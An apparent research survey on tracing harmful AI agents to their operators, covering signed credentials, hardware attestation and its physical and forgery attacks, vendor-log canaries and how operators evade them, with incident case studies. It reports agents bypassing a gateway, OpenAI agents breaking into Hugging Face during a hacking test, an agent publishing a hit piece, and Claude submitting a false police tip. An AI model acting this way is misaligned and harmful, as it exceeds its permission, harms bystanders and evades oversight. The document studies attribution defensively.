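The comparison suggests that credentials naming the user do little by themselves to prevent harm, though they may help with attribution afterwards. However, one designer ran these tests on their own system and compared it with imitations of published designs. The gateway also works only if every action passes through it. In tests with two agent programs that kept their built-in tools, the model used those tools and never sent requests through the gateway.

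The gateway's records are also limited as evidence, because its signatures use a secret that it shares with the user. The gateway could have produced any of these signatures itself. It can use them to identify who sent a message, but they can't prove the sender's identity to a court that doesn't trust the gateway. Meunier and Major prohibit shared secrets in Web Bot Auth partly for this reason.

### Limiting what an agent can do

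A service can control what a visitor can do even when the visitor's identity is missing, stolen or misleading. Loosemore proposes checking an agent's credentials when it has them, and applying safeguards to consequential actions whether it has them or not. These safeguards include spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, receipts, and a way to undo the action.

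A bank that delays large payments to new recipients gives the customer time to object, so it doesn't need to know whether the customer, an agent or a hijacked agent requested the payment. A receipt also helps with attribution, because it may alert the customer while the vendor and the bank still have their logs.

Limits inconvenience honest users. Frequent confirmations remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and people may approve them without reading. A cap on each account is also weak against an operator who can open many accounts, and tracing codes have the same weakness.

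The approach works best where a service has to approve an action, such as a payment or a change to a medical record. It offers much less protection against harassment or defamation. Publishing a hostile blog post takes almost no effort and needs no approval from the victim, and deleting it later doesn't make readers forget it.

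## Hardware and cryptographic proof of which program ran

A signature on an agent's request shows which key signed it, but the key's holder can run any program. A company could register a cautious shopping agent, earn merchants' trust with it, and then switch to an aggressive one that signs with the same key. The merchants' signature checks would still succeed. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between "who holds the key" and "what code is running".

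There are two main ways to show which program ran. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of which program it is running. Alternatively, software can produce a mathematical proof that a particular program computed a particular result.

### How a chip attests to a program

Attestation usually relies on a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer that other software on the machine should be unable to read or change, even if the machine's owner controls that software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) sets out what the signed evidence may contain. In a typical exchange with a distant service:

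1. The processor loads the program into the enclave and computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The service sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number, and details such as the chip's security version and configuration.
4. The service checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the random number is the one it just sent. An old report would contain the wrong number.
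5. The service compares the measurement and other details with its own list of what it accepts.

The measurement changes if anything in the measured program changes, but it doesn't reveal what the program does. The service must already have a record of which program each measurement belongs to, and someone must have examined that program.

A large language model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), so a report from the main processor covers only part of the system. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places an Nvidia GPU's report inside the Intel processor's report, so that one signature covers both. The system is meant for computers supplied by strangers and keeps the disk encrypted unless attestation succeeds. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to properties of large generative models. It assumes that the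 Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU report correctly, and its threat model excludes physical attacks.

Even a genuine report can mislead a service that can't tell whether it is talking to the machine that produced the report. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways to tie a report to an encrypted connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). With each of the seven, a client could check a legitimate server and still send its data to a malicious one. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. A service that checks agents in a similar way might attribute messages from another computer to an attested agent.

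### From copy protection to the cloud

The idea of using a chip to prove which software is running grew out of copy protection. After people broke the deliberately obscured code in DVD player programs, Intel began looking for hardware protection. In the early 2000s, Intel, Microsoft and other large companies formed the Trusted Computing Group to build DRM into the PC itself, as Anderson recounts in *Copyright and DRM*.

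Microsoft hoped to give ordinary users similar controls, so that they could send an email that the recipient could never copy and that would vanish after a month. Corporate customers disliked being locked in to Microsoft's products, and Microsoft couldn't get the necessary parts of Windows to work. The attempt to build DRM into the PC failed, but it led to TPM chips, which help check the software a computer starts with, and to enclaves in Arm processors. Intel eventually introduced its own enclaves, called SGX.

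Cloud computing gave enclaves a new purpose. A company that rents a server may want to hide its data from the server's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer on which customers can run their existing software. SGX protects only selected parts of an application, and Intel is retiring it after the Xeon 7, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026).

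The move to servers also weakened the protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up some of the safeguards it had used in its PC enclaves to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Like a pay-TV smartcard, the chip has to protect its secrets from the person who has it.

### Binding Agent ID

Binding Agent ID (BAID), the system designed by Lin and colleagues, shows how such proof might identify an agent. It gives each agent an identifier that combines a hash of the agent's program, a hash of its security configuration, an identifier for its user and a readable name. The user registers this combined identifier on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. A laptop retailer's sales agent, for example, would have an identifier that links its code to the retailer's sales division.

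BAID does not use an enclave. When the agent deals with a stranger, its software supplies mathematical proofs of three things:

- The operator's face matches the owner's stored template. Software turns each face into a list of 128 numbers and checks that the two lists are similar enough.
- The agent's configuration has the same hash as the one on the ledger.
- At each turn, the registered program correctly processed the user's request, the model's reply and the results of any tools.

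Each proof also checks the one before it, so nobody can reorder or replace steps without breaking the chain. Separately, the user signs a credential that specifies what the agent may do and for how long.

BAID ties an action to a program and configuration more firmly than to a model. The language model runs on a remote server, and the proof shows that the reply came from that server (OpenAI's, for example) but not which model the server ran. A checker still has to trust the vendor about that. To link the action to a particular model, the vendor would have to attest its own machines or prove its own computations.

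BAID's link between an agent and a person also has limits. The face proof covers only the comparison of the two lists, so a checker has to trust that the user's device photographed a live person. BAID also lets users register without revealing their real names. The ledger can show that a verified person owns an agent, but an investigator would probably need help from the institution that verified the owner to identify them.

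As with signed requests, a hijacked agent would still pass verification, but the record of each turn could help an auditor find when the malicious instructions arrived.

### What a mathematical proof costs

BAID produces its proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This software records each step of a program's run, then computes a proof that the record satisfies equations encoding the program's rules. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the program or seeing private inputs, such as the face template. The checker has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip manufacturer.

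Lin and colleagues measured their prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Stage | Running the program | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
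| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Producing a proof took about 1,700 to 2,600 times as long as running the program. Proving the three turns and the two checks before them took almost three minutes. That delay might be acceptable for a large purchase, but an agent that took 1,000 turns would need almost 11 hours to prove them on the same computer.

The chain also gets longer with each turn. If its size and checking time kept growing at the rate in the table, the final proof after 1,000 turns would be about 250 megabytes and take about 25 seconds to check.

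These times cover only the agent's own software, not the language model, which requires far more computation. An enclave avoids the extra computation of a proof because it runs the program directly and then signs a report, but anyone who relies on the report has to trust the chip.

### Attacks on server enclaves

Researchers published three physical attacks on server enclaves in 2025 and another in September 2026. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail. Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM and DDRop with colleagues elsewhere, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, report the later attack. The attacks differ in the access they need and in which guarantee fails:

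| Attack | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Direct physical access to the server | Secrecy of SGX enclaves, including their attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access and a device costing less than €50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, control of the operating system and equipment costing under $1,000 | Attestation on fully updated Intel machines, and secrecy of AMD enclaves |
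| DDRop | One brief visit, control of the server's software and $159 in parts | Attestation on Intel TDX, and protection of virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers |

Earlier work put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, so they seemed feasible only for governments and large laboratories. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts and consider the attack within reach of hobbyists. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

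For attribution, a forged report is worse than a leaked secret because it can make one program's actions look like another's. Chuang and colleagues could use the keys they had taken to sign any report without an enclave. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran language-model software without protection while still passing Nvidia's check. In DDRop, an attacker could start a virtual machine containing a backdoor and obtain a valid report naming a legitimate program. Even the stronger of TDX's two integrity modes would not prevent this.

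Two other attacks needed no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan chips derive their attestation keys. XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed that whoever controls the software on an AMD SEV-SNP server could read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. These results are arguably more damaging to AMD's claims than the physical attacks, because SEV-SNP is specifically meant to protect customers from hostile software on the server.

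### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD both say their server enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) declined to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities, though it said an optional integrity mode on newer processors could help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel did not change its position after the third attack (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD said it planned no mitigations (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

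SecurityWeek reported that software and firmware updates cannot fix Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way processors encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can correct.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a server in a well-guarded data centre, where the cloud company has a reputation to protect and the customer can't get near the machine. Some risk remains, as De Meulemeester and colleagues point out, from rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access.

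Hardware attestation is much less useful if an agent's operator owns the server, because the person whose honesty is in question then has physical access to the chip. Chuang and colleagues found that some blockchain networks accept any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is. A service that accepted agents on the same terms would be relying on the chip to resist physical attacks by its owner.

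Since TEE.fail, some of these networks have started checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. Intel similarly advises people who rely on attestation to check how well a machine is physically protected, and says that owners can identify which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse enclaves. All these measures require trusting a company again, which many users of enclaves had hoped to avoid. That is less of a drawback for attribution, because investigators can question a named company.

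### Who would agree to attest

Attestation mainly benefits operators who want others to believe them. If a customer accuses a company of secretly changing its agent's instructions, the company could use attested records to show that the approved version was running. A merchant could accept large orders only from agents attested to be running a program it has examined.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposed audit records can include attestation, which is evidence of what was running, and in what configuration, when an agent acted. This evidence can range from a signed statement by the agent's own software to a check by an outside verifier, so a record marked "attested" may prove very little. They suggest pairing attestation with an append-only public log, which shows that a record existed at a certain time and has not been replaced since, though neither measure helps if everyone involved colludes.

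They also suggest recording when attestation is missing, but a missing attestation, like a missing signature, is informative only where every honest agent is expected to attest.

An operator who wants to stay unknown can decline to prove which program ran. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to provide proof only if GitHub or the blog's host had required it, and that requirement would have placed the same burden on every other automated account.

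Even then, a report might not have distinguished Rathbun from other agents. Many operators run OpenClaw, and the instructions that make one agent behave differently from another are in separate text files. If the measurement covers only the program, it is the same for a harmless assistant and an agent that attacks people. If it covers the text files too, every edit changes it, and somebody has to decide whether the new instructions are acceptable.

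## Tracing an agent through its vendor's logs

Unlike signatures and attestation, a vendor's logs don't depend on the operator's cooperation. A hosted model has to receive an agent's input to respond to it, and the vendor can record that input against an account. But the right record is hard to find among everyone else's. Chocron and colleagues propose canaries, which are distinctive content that someone places where the agent will read it. If the agent's software passes a canary on to the model, the canary will appear in the vendor's log.

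### From a victim's report to an account

Victims do not contact the vendor themselves. They report the agent to an authority, such as a police force or a company that the vendor has registered in advance. The search then has five steps:

1. The authority judges from the report whether the operator is likely to be hiding.
2. It places one or more canaries where the agent will read them, and notes the time.
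3. It sends the canaries and the time to vendors that might host the model.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active around that time.
5. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the operator itself, or give the account details to the authority if the law allows.

If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. This is easy if the agent keeps harassing the same person, and feasible if it is working through a company's list of employees. It is much harder if the authority knows only what kind of target the agent prefers. The authority can plant a file or page that sends an alert when something opens it, which also shows when it was opened.

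Security companies already sell similar bait. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) announced decoys for AI agents and argued that agents may be even easier to lure than human intruders because they pursue their objectives so persistently. Such decoys help a company detect an intruding agent, but the company would still need help from the agent's vendor to find the account behind it.

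The time limits the search to sessions that were active in the window, so the vendor's work depends on the number of those sessions rather than the total it has stored. Vendors already hold each input as a sequence of tokens, and Chocron and colleagues found that searching the tokens directly was about twice as fast as searching the text.

### Why the signal travels into the agent

Unlike a watermark, which has to survive from the vendor to the victim, a canary starts with the authority and has to survive until it reaches the vendor. Chocron and colleagues chose this direction because only the vendor knows which account ran which session. To look up the account, the vendor needs something that the authority can describe and that also appears in the log.

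They argue that a watermark can show at best which model wrote a text. That is true of the text watermarks in commercial use, but the per-account marks that other researchers have tested could in principle identify a customer. Unlike watermarks, canaries also work when the agent produces no text that an outsider can see, such as when it only opens files or runs commands. They also don't require the vendor to mark every customer's output in case one customer causes harm.

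The disadvantage is that the authority usually has to act while the agent is still active, because it cannot plant a canary for an agent that has already stopped. A watermark in an old message may still be readable years later.

As a partial workaround, a passage that the agent is known to have read can serve as a canary if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions in the window. A victim who sent the agent a distinctive message may therefore have unknowingly supplied a usable canary, provided the vendor still has the log.

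### Exact text and meaning

The simplest canary is a string of random characters, which the vendor finds by searching its logs for an exact match. One standard format, the UUID, contains 122 random bits, so an accidental match is practically impossible. When conversations reached the model unchanged, Chocron and colleagues recovered almost all of these canaries with almost no false positives.

This would probably have been enough for MJ Rathbun, whose operator apparently rewrote nothing. Someone could have put a random string in a reply to the agent on GitHub and asked vendors to search their logs for it. The operator rotated between vendors, so the string might have appeared in only one vendor's logs, and the authority would have had to ask several.

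A single exact-text canary is unreliable if the operator has another model rewrite what the agent reads. An earlier version of the paper reports in its main results that about 20 percent of such canaries survived paraphrasing in conversations, but an appendix gives about 60 percent.

Canaries can also disappear when nobody is trying to hide anything. Many agents strip a web page down to its main text before passing it to the model, which removes identifiers in the page's hidden code. Identifiers in the visible text survived much more often. Even when a language model chose what to keep, each kind of visible identifier survived more than 60 percent of the time.

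For operators who paraphrase, the paper proposes semantic canaries, which are recognisable properties of the content rather than particular words. In a conversation, the property might be a habit of citing authorities, giving very precise times or using Latin phrases. A web page might read like a library catalogue or a charity's site. The vendor finds these properties with a trained classifier. They can survive a paraphrase that changes every word, but innocent people also cite authorities and use Latin phrases, so false matches become a real problem.

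Either kind of canary is hardest to remove when it is part of something the agent needs. For example, an agent exploring a network has to see filenames, so its operator can't remove all of them.

### Requiring several properties at once

No single stylistic property is rare enough to identify a session. The authority therefore picks k properties at random from a longer list, keeps the choice secret from the operator, and includes all of them in what the agent reads. The vendor treats a session as a match if it finds at least m of them in the session.

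Suppose the list has 30 properties and the operator disguises 10 of them without knowing which ones the authority picked. Suppose also that each property turns up by chance in 5 percent of innocent sessions, independently of the others.

| Properties planted (k) | Matches required (m) | Chance that the operator escapes | Chance that an innocent session matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 19% | 0.12% |
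| 9 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.84% |
| 9 | 5 | 10% | 0.003% |

Planting more properties while keeping the threshold at three makes escape much harder but produces more false matches. Raising the threshold as well makes both escape and false matches less likely than in the first row. The improvement is likely to be smaller in practice, because habits of style are not independent. For example, someone who gives exact figures may well cite authorities too.

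The calculation also depends on how many properties the operator can disguise. With nine planted and three required, an operator who disguises 20 of the 30 escapes 34 percent of the time, and one who disguises all 30 always escapes. Chocron and colleagues argue that disguising this many would damage the content so much that the agent could no longer do its job. Testing this claim requires experiments.

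### Results in three settings

The conversation test used 360,000 conversations generated by the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, half with planted properties and half without. Each had 12 turns, six from the agent and six from the person it was talking to, and the canaries went into the person's messages.

An earlier version of the paper used 10,000 public web pages, which a model rewrote to add properties such as an urgent sales layout with countdown banners. In the third setting, an agent tried to solve 15 hacking exercises on websites the researchers had built for the purpose.

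The table shows how often the vendor's search found the right session. In the conversation and hacking tests, the paraphrasing model did not know the list of possible properties. In informed rewriting, the adversary knew the list and tried to replace the properties with others.

| Setting | No adversary | Paraphrase | Informed rewriting | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 5 properties planted | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
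| Web pages, 5 planted and 3 required | About 100% | 82% | Not in this test | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises, 7 planted and 5 required | 100% | 96.9% | 84.4% | 3.8% |

The web result is better than it looks because the paraphrasing model in that test had the list, although it lacked information about which five properties were on the page.

The fall to 19.2 percent in conversations is the most serious result against the method. The adversary had more help there than in the hacking exercises, because the rewriting model received the properties that a detector had found in each message, not just the general list. This probably explains part of the gap between 19.2 and 84.4 percent. As with watermark detectors, a vendor would have good reason to keep its classifier private.

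Planting more properties in each conversation helped. After informed rewriting, a search that required two matches found only 20 percent of sessions when three properties were planted, but 92 percent when nine were. With nine planted, requiring four matches instead of two lowered the share found to 47 percent but let through fewer innocent sessions.

The number of properties anyone can plant in a chat is also limited. An earlier experiment put 20 into each chat and recovered more than 97 percent of sessions after paraphrasing, with a false positive rate of about 1 percent. But the person in those chats sent only six messages. A harassment victim would struggle to fit 20 habits of style into so few without sounding strange, so the authority would probably need software to write the messages.

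### Text length and small samples

The false positive rate depends on how much text each session contains. In the earlier experiment, the vendor could keep the rate near 1 percent in 12-turn chats by requiring 7 of the 20 properties to match. Accidental matches were more likely in 40-turn forum threads, so the vendor had to require about 13, and recovery fell to about 73 percent. A vendor's log contains sessions of different lengths, so a threshold tested on short chats could flag far too many long sessions.

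The pages in the hacking exercises were so short that the classifier, with the strict setting used for ordinary web pages, found only 71.9 percent of sessions even when nobody interfered. Chocron and colleagues loosened the setting until the classifier found 100 percent of sessions. They acknowledge that they chose the looser setting after seeing the results, which tends to make the reported performance look better than it would in a new test.

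The hacking results also come from few sessions. The false positive rate is based on 150 innocent sessions. The comparison of the two kinds of rewriting used 130 pairs of sessions across four values of k, or about 30 pairs per value. The 84.4 percent figure could easily be ten points too high or too low.

The researchers also didn't run innocent hacking sessions through the rewriting models. A model that replaces one property with another could create a match by accident, so they don't know how many false positives rewriting might add. In the conversation test, models from the same family wrote the conversations, inserted the canaries and did the rewriting, and the researchers recommend mixing models from different families in future work.

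### What evasion costs the operator

The best evidence that evasion hurts the agent comes from exact-text canaries in the hacking exercises. Without interference, the agent solved 23 of 45 attempts, or 51 percent. When a filter designed to remove the canaries cleaned everything the agent read, it solved 4 of 45, or 9 percent. A more general privacy filter, not designed for canaries, reduced the rate to 27 percent.

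The filter designed with the canaries in mind also missed many of them. It missed those in filenames, which the agent often needed, 77 percent of the time, and those in hidden form fields 50 percent of the time. An operator who used this filter would have ruined the agent's performance and might still have been caught. However, the agent ran on a fairly small model, and performance might suffer less with a more capable agent or a more careful filter.

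The evidence is much weaker for semantic canaries. The agent solved 46 percent of exercises with no properties planted, and 50 percent with three planted and no rewriting. With five planted, it solved 21 percent without rewriting, 18 percent with paraphrasing and 25 percent with informed rewriting by the strongest adversary. The slight improvement from no rewriting to informed rewriting can only be noise.

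In conversations, informed rewriting lost some of the messages' content. That may not matter much to a scammer, because an agent that persuades people to send money needs the gist of what they say but probably not details such as Latin phrases.

### Why a match is not proof

Suppose a vendor searches a window of its logs that contains 10,000 innocent sessions and the one that caused the harm. At a false positive rate of 1.5 percent, the search returns about 150 innocent sessions, plus the right one if it finds it. Chocron and colleagues reduced the false positive rate to 0.2 percent by planting nine properties and requiring six of them. At that rate, the search would still return about 20 innocent sessions, and it found only 79.0 percent of the target sessions.

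| Result applied to the window | Innocent sessions flagged | Chance of finding the right session | Chance that any one flagged session is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 planted, no adversary | 150 | 96.4% | About 1 in 157 |
| 5 planted, informed rewriting | 150 | 19.2% | About 1 in 780 |
| 9 planted, 6 required | 20 | 79.0% | About 1 in 26 |

Even in the best of these cases, someone who treated a match as proof would accuse an innocent customer about 25 times out of 26. The vendor would need a false-match rate below 0.01 percent to expect fewer than one false candidate in this window. The hacking test had only 150 innocent sessions, far too few to show a rate that low.

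Real searches could be harder, because a large vendor may have far more than 10,000 sessions in a window. If the authority doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, it has to ask several, and every candidate session from the wrong vendors will be a false match.

Chocron and colleagues intend the search to support human review, not to trigger automatic penalties. The vendor ranks the sessions by how well they match, and reviewers check a short list of the best matches, much as security staff check alerts from intrusion detectors. They can compare these sessions with the messages the victim received, which should quickly rule out most of the innocent ones. The search is still useful at this error rate because reviewers can check 20 sessions but usually can't check 10,000.

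A long random string avoids nearly all of these false matches, but finding it in a session shows only that the session received the canary, not that it did the harm. A search engine's agent may also read the string if the authority puts it on a public page, and the victim's own AI assistant may have summarised an email thread that contains it. Reviewers would have to exclude such sessions before accusing anyone.

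### What the method needs

Vendor logs can help trace an agent only if its model runs on a company's servers, so this method doesn't work on operators who run an open-weight model themselves. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated attackers often use a vendor because they want the most capable models, but that reason is weaker for tasks such as harassment.

The vendor must also have kept the log. OpenAI (2025), in its policy on government requests for user data, promises to preserve records for up to 90 days when an agency makes a valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. It warns that it may not keep them without such a request. An authority can ask for preservation the same day it plants a fresh canary, but if it relies on an old message, it may ask too late. Semantic canaries would also require the vendor to keep the classifier's inputs readily available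 for every session in the window.

Vendors also have to agree to search their logs honestly and without alerting the operator. Existing policies don't fit this well. OpenAI requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which an authority with a canary can't do. OpenAI also normally notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Its policy covers only government agencies, while the protocol would let companies act as authorities too.

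A search of this general kind has nevertheless happened. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses a US warrant for the account of a ChatGPT user suspected of running websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The suspect had told an undercover officer about specific prompts and ChatGPT's replies. Investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI for the account that matched them, and OpenAI apparently complied.

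The case shows that a vendor can find an account from the content of a session, though it involved no canary and the suspect was using a chatbot rather than operating an agent. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely in this case because the warrant covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific replies.

Finally, the authority needs a way to reach the agent. The web tests came closest to planting canaries for an agent that chooses its own route, but the researchers controlled the pages and knew the agent would read them. They have not fully tested the method on agents whose next move is uncertain. The evidence for it is therefore strongest for agents that keep returning to the same victim or that answer messages.

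### Misuse of search requests

A system that can identify a harmful agent's operator can also identify someone who has done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues name surveillance, retaliation and unauthorised unmasking as the main risks. They propose limiting requests to registered authorities with a legitimate interest, keeping an auditable record of every request, and having the vendor review each case before it discloses a name or takes action. Legal process would govern disclosure.

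Letting the vendor deal with the operator directly is also a useful safeguard. If a badly configured agent is overloading a server, the vendor can warn the operator or slow the agent down, and the authority doesn't need to learn who the operator is.

The wider worry is that searches will start from content instead of from a suspect. Police have already used "reverse" warrants to make companies search everyone's records for people who were near a certain place or typed a certain phrase. Pfefferkorn notes that a search for everyone who looked up an address might find an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining a suspect's location data from Google with such a warrant counted as a search under the Constitution.

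Searching for a random string that the authority wrote itself is much less intrusive than those searches, because only sessions that received the string will match. Semantic canaries are more intrusive because the vendor has to run a classifier over every session in the window, and reviewers may then read the conversations of dozens of innocent customers. A dishonest authority could also pass off an ordinary phrase, such as the name of a protest, as a canary. A vendor that accepted only long random strings could spot this fairly easily, but there is no equally simple check for a semantic search.

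EFF asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands for user data in court, to notify users before complying with a demand, and to publish how many demands they receive. The first and third promises are compatible with canary searches and would make abuse easier to notice. Advance notice is harder to reconcile with these searches, since an operator who learns of one can shut the agent down or switch vendors. A vendor could notify the operator afterwards, as OpenAI already does when a legal ban on telling the user expires. Innocent customers whose sessions reviewers had read would also need to be told, but the protocol doesn't provide for that.

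## How investigators attributed real incidents

Investigators used ordinary evidence, such as activity logs and stolen credentials, in four prominent incidents from 2025 and 2026. As far as published accounts show, no watermark, signature or hardware proof helped identify the source in any of them. In one case, most of what is known about the operator comes from an anonymous confession.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

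On 13 July 2026 Hugging Face cut off an intruder that had been moving through its internal systems. Three days later, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

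The events showed what the agent had done on Hugging Face's computers, and its methods suggested software built for security research.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs from an outside computer that the agent had taken over and used as a base. According to the company's technical timeline of 27 July, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, investigators compared these logs with their own and recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

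The outside computer belonged to a bystander. A customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left a program there open to anyone. The intruder also stored files in a stranger's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a login already exposed online. An investigator who stopped at either place would have blamed the wrong party, as in Herbert Lin's example of the woman in Arkansas. Even a correct account can cast suspicion on the wrong company. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face amended its timeline to make clear that nobody had broken into Modal itself.

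OpenAI had the opposite problem. It was running the agents in a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and had transcripts of their commands and reasoning, but it did not know that they had broken into another company.

OpenAI's later technical report describes two earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym test that was probing the internal network, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July responders found an administrator-level compromise of the service that supplied the agents with software. They took the service offline, and hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI could therefore trace suspicious activity to a particular test before the intrusion began, but it had no reason yet to look for an outside victim.

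The two investigations came together within a few days:

- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also come across the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server.
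- On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. Whichever date is right, OpenAI asked the victim about the attack without knowing that its own agents had carried it out.

The credentials worked much like accidental canaries, because the same distinctive strings appeared in the victim's investigation and in the agents' files. OpenAI concluded from this match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. That caution was reasonable because the agents had found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, where another attacker could also have found them, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the two replaced credentials were among them. The shared account and the server name were harder to explain as coincidence.

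Once the companies had made the connection, the attribution was unusually detailed. OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so there was no customer to identify. It named an unreleased research model as the main source of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 700 agents that took part. (METR here is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, not the image-watermarking method of the same name.) Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

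### The matplotlib agent's operator

Nobody investigating MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, publicly identified its operator. The software was the easiest thing to recognise. Willison noticed that the agent's GitHub profile displayed a row of crustacean emoji, which are associated with OpenClaw. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943, but the persona did not help identify the operator.

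The best forensic evidence was the account's public activity, which anyone could download. Shambaugh plotted it by time of day, a method that can hint at where a human attacker lives. But the agent worked around the clock and often responded to other people, so the pattern mostly showed when Americans were using GitHub.

The agent's own statements were not reliable either. In one comment, it mentioned new guidance from its operator but also claimed to have deployed itself and written the guidance.

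In an anonymous statement about a week after the attack, the operator said they had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and published the file that defined its personality. According to The Decoder, the file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. The operator sent the agent short messages such as "Respond how you want" and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

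The operator also refused to give their name. *Hit Agent*, a blog post by thinkingaides, reproduces a Hacker News comment that quotes the operator: "I'm not going to tell you who I am." The commenter asked why anyone should believe a human wrote the confession, since an agent could also have written it.

The confession soon became harder to check. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator had deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The deletion may well have destroyed the history of the personality file, which Shambaugh had asked to see and which could have shown whether the agent or its operator wrote the more aggressive lines.

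Public investigation therefore identified the agent's software and its GitHub account, but not the model that wrote the post, the vendor account that paid for it or the operator. GitHub and the vendors whose models the operator used may each have had useful records.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in a report on unintended actions Claude took during the company's evaluations and internal use. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case that month. The tip had been marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

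The police had the tip but no particular reason to investigate it. Anthropic had access to its own agents' activity but took two months to notice and report what one of them had done. As in the Hugging Face case, the vendor was also the operator, so Anthropic had no customer to trace once it had found the action, and the delay was mainly due to a failure to detect it.

If the web request had been signed, the police could have used the signature to find out which company to contact. That would have helped only if someone had thought the tip worth checking, which is unlikely for a message marked as spam.

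### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

In this case, the investigation started with the vendor, Anthropic, and then identified the victims. An agent that attacks a network has to handle information about its target, so Anthropic could link the sessions to the organisations under attack as well as to the accounts behind them.

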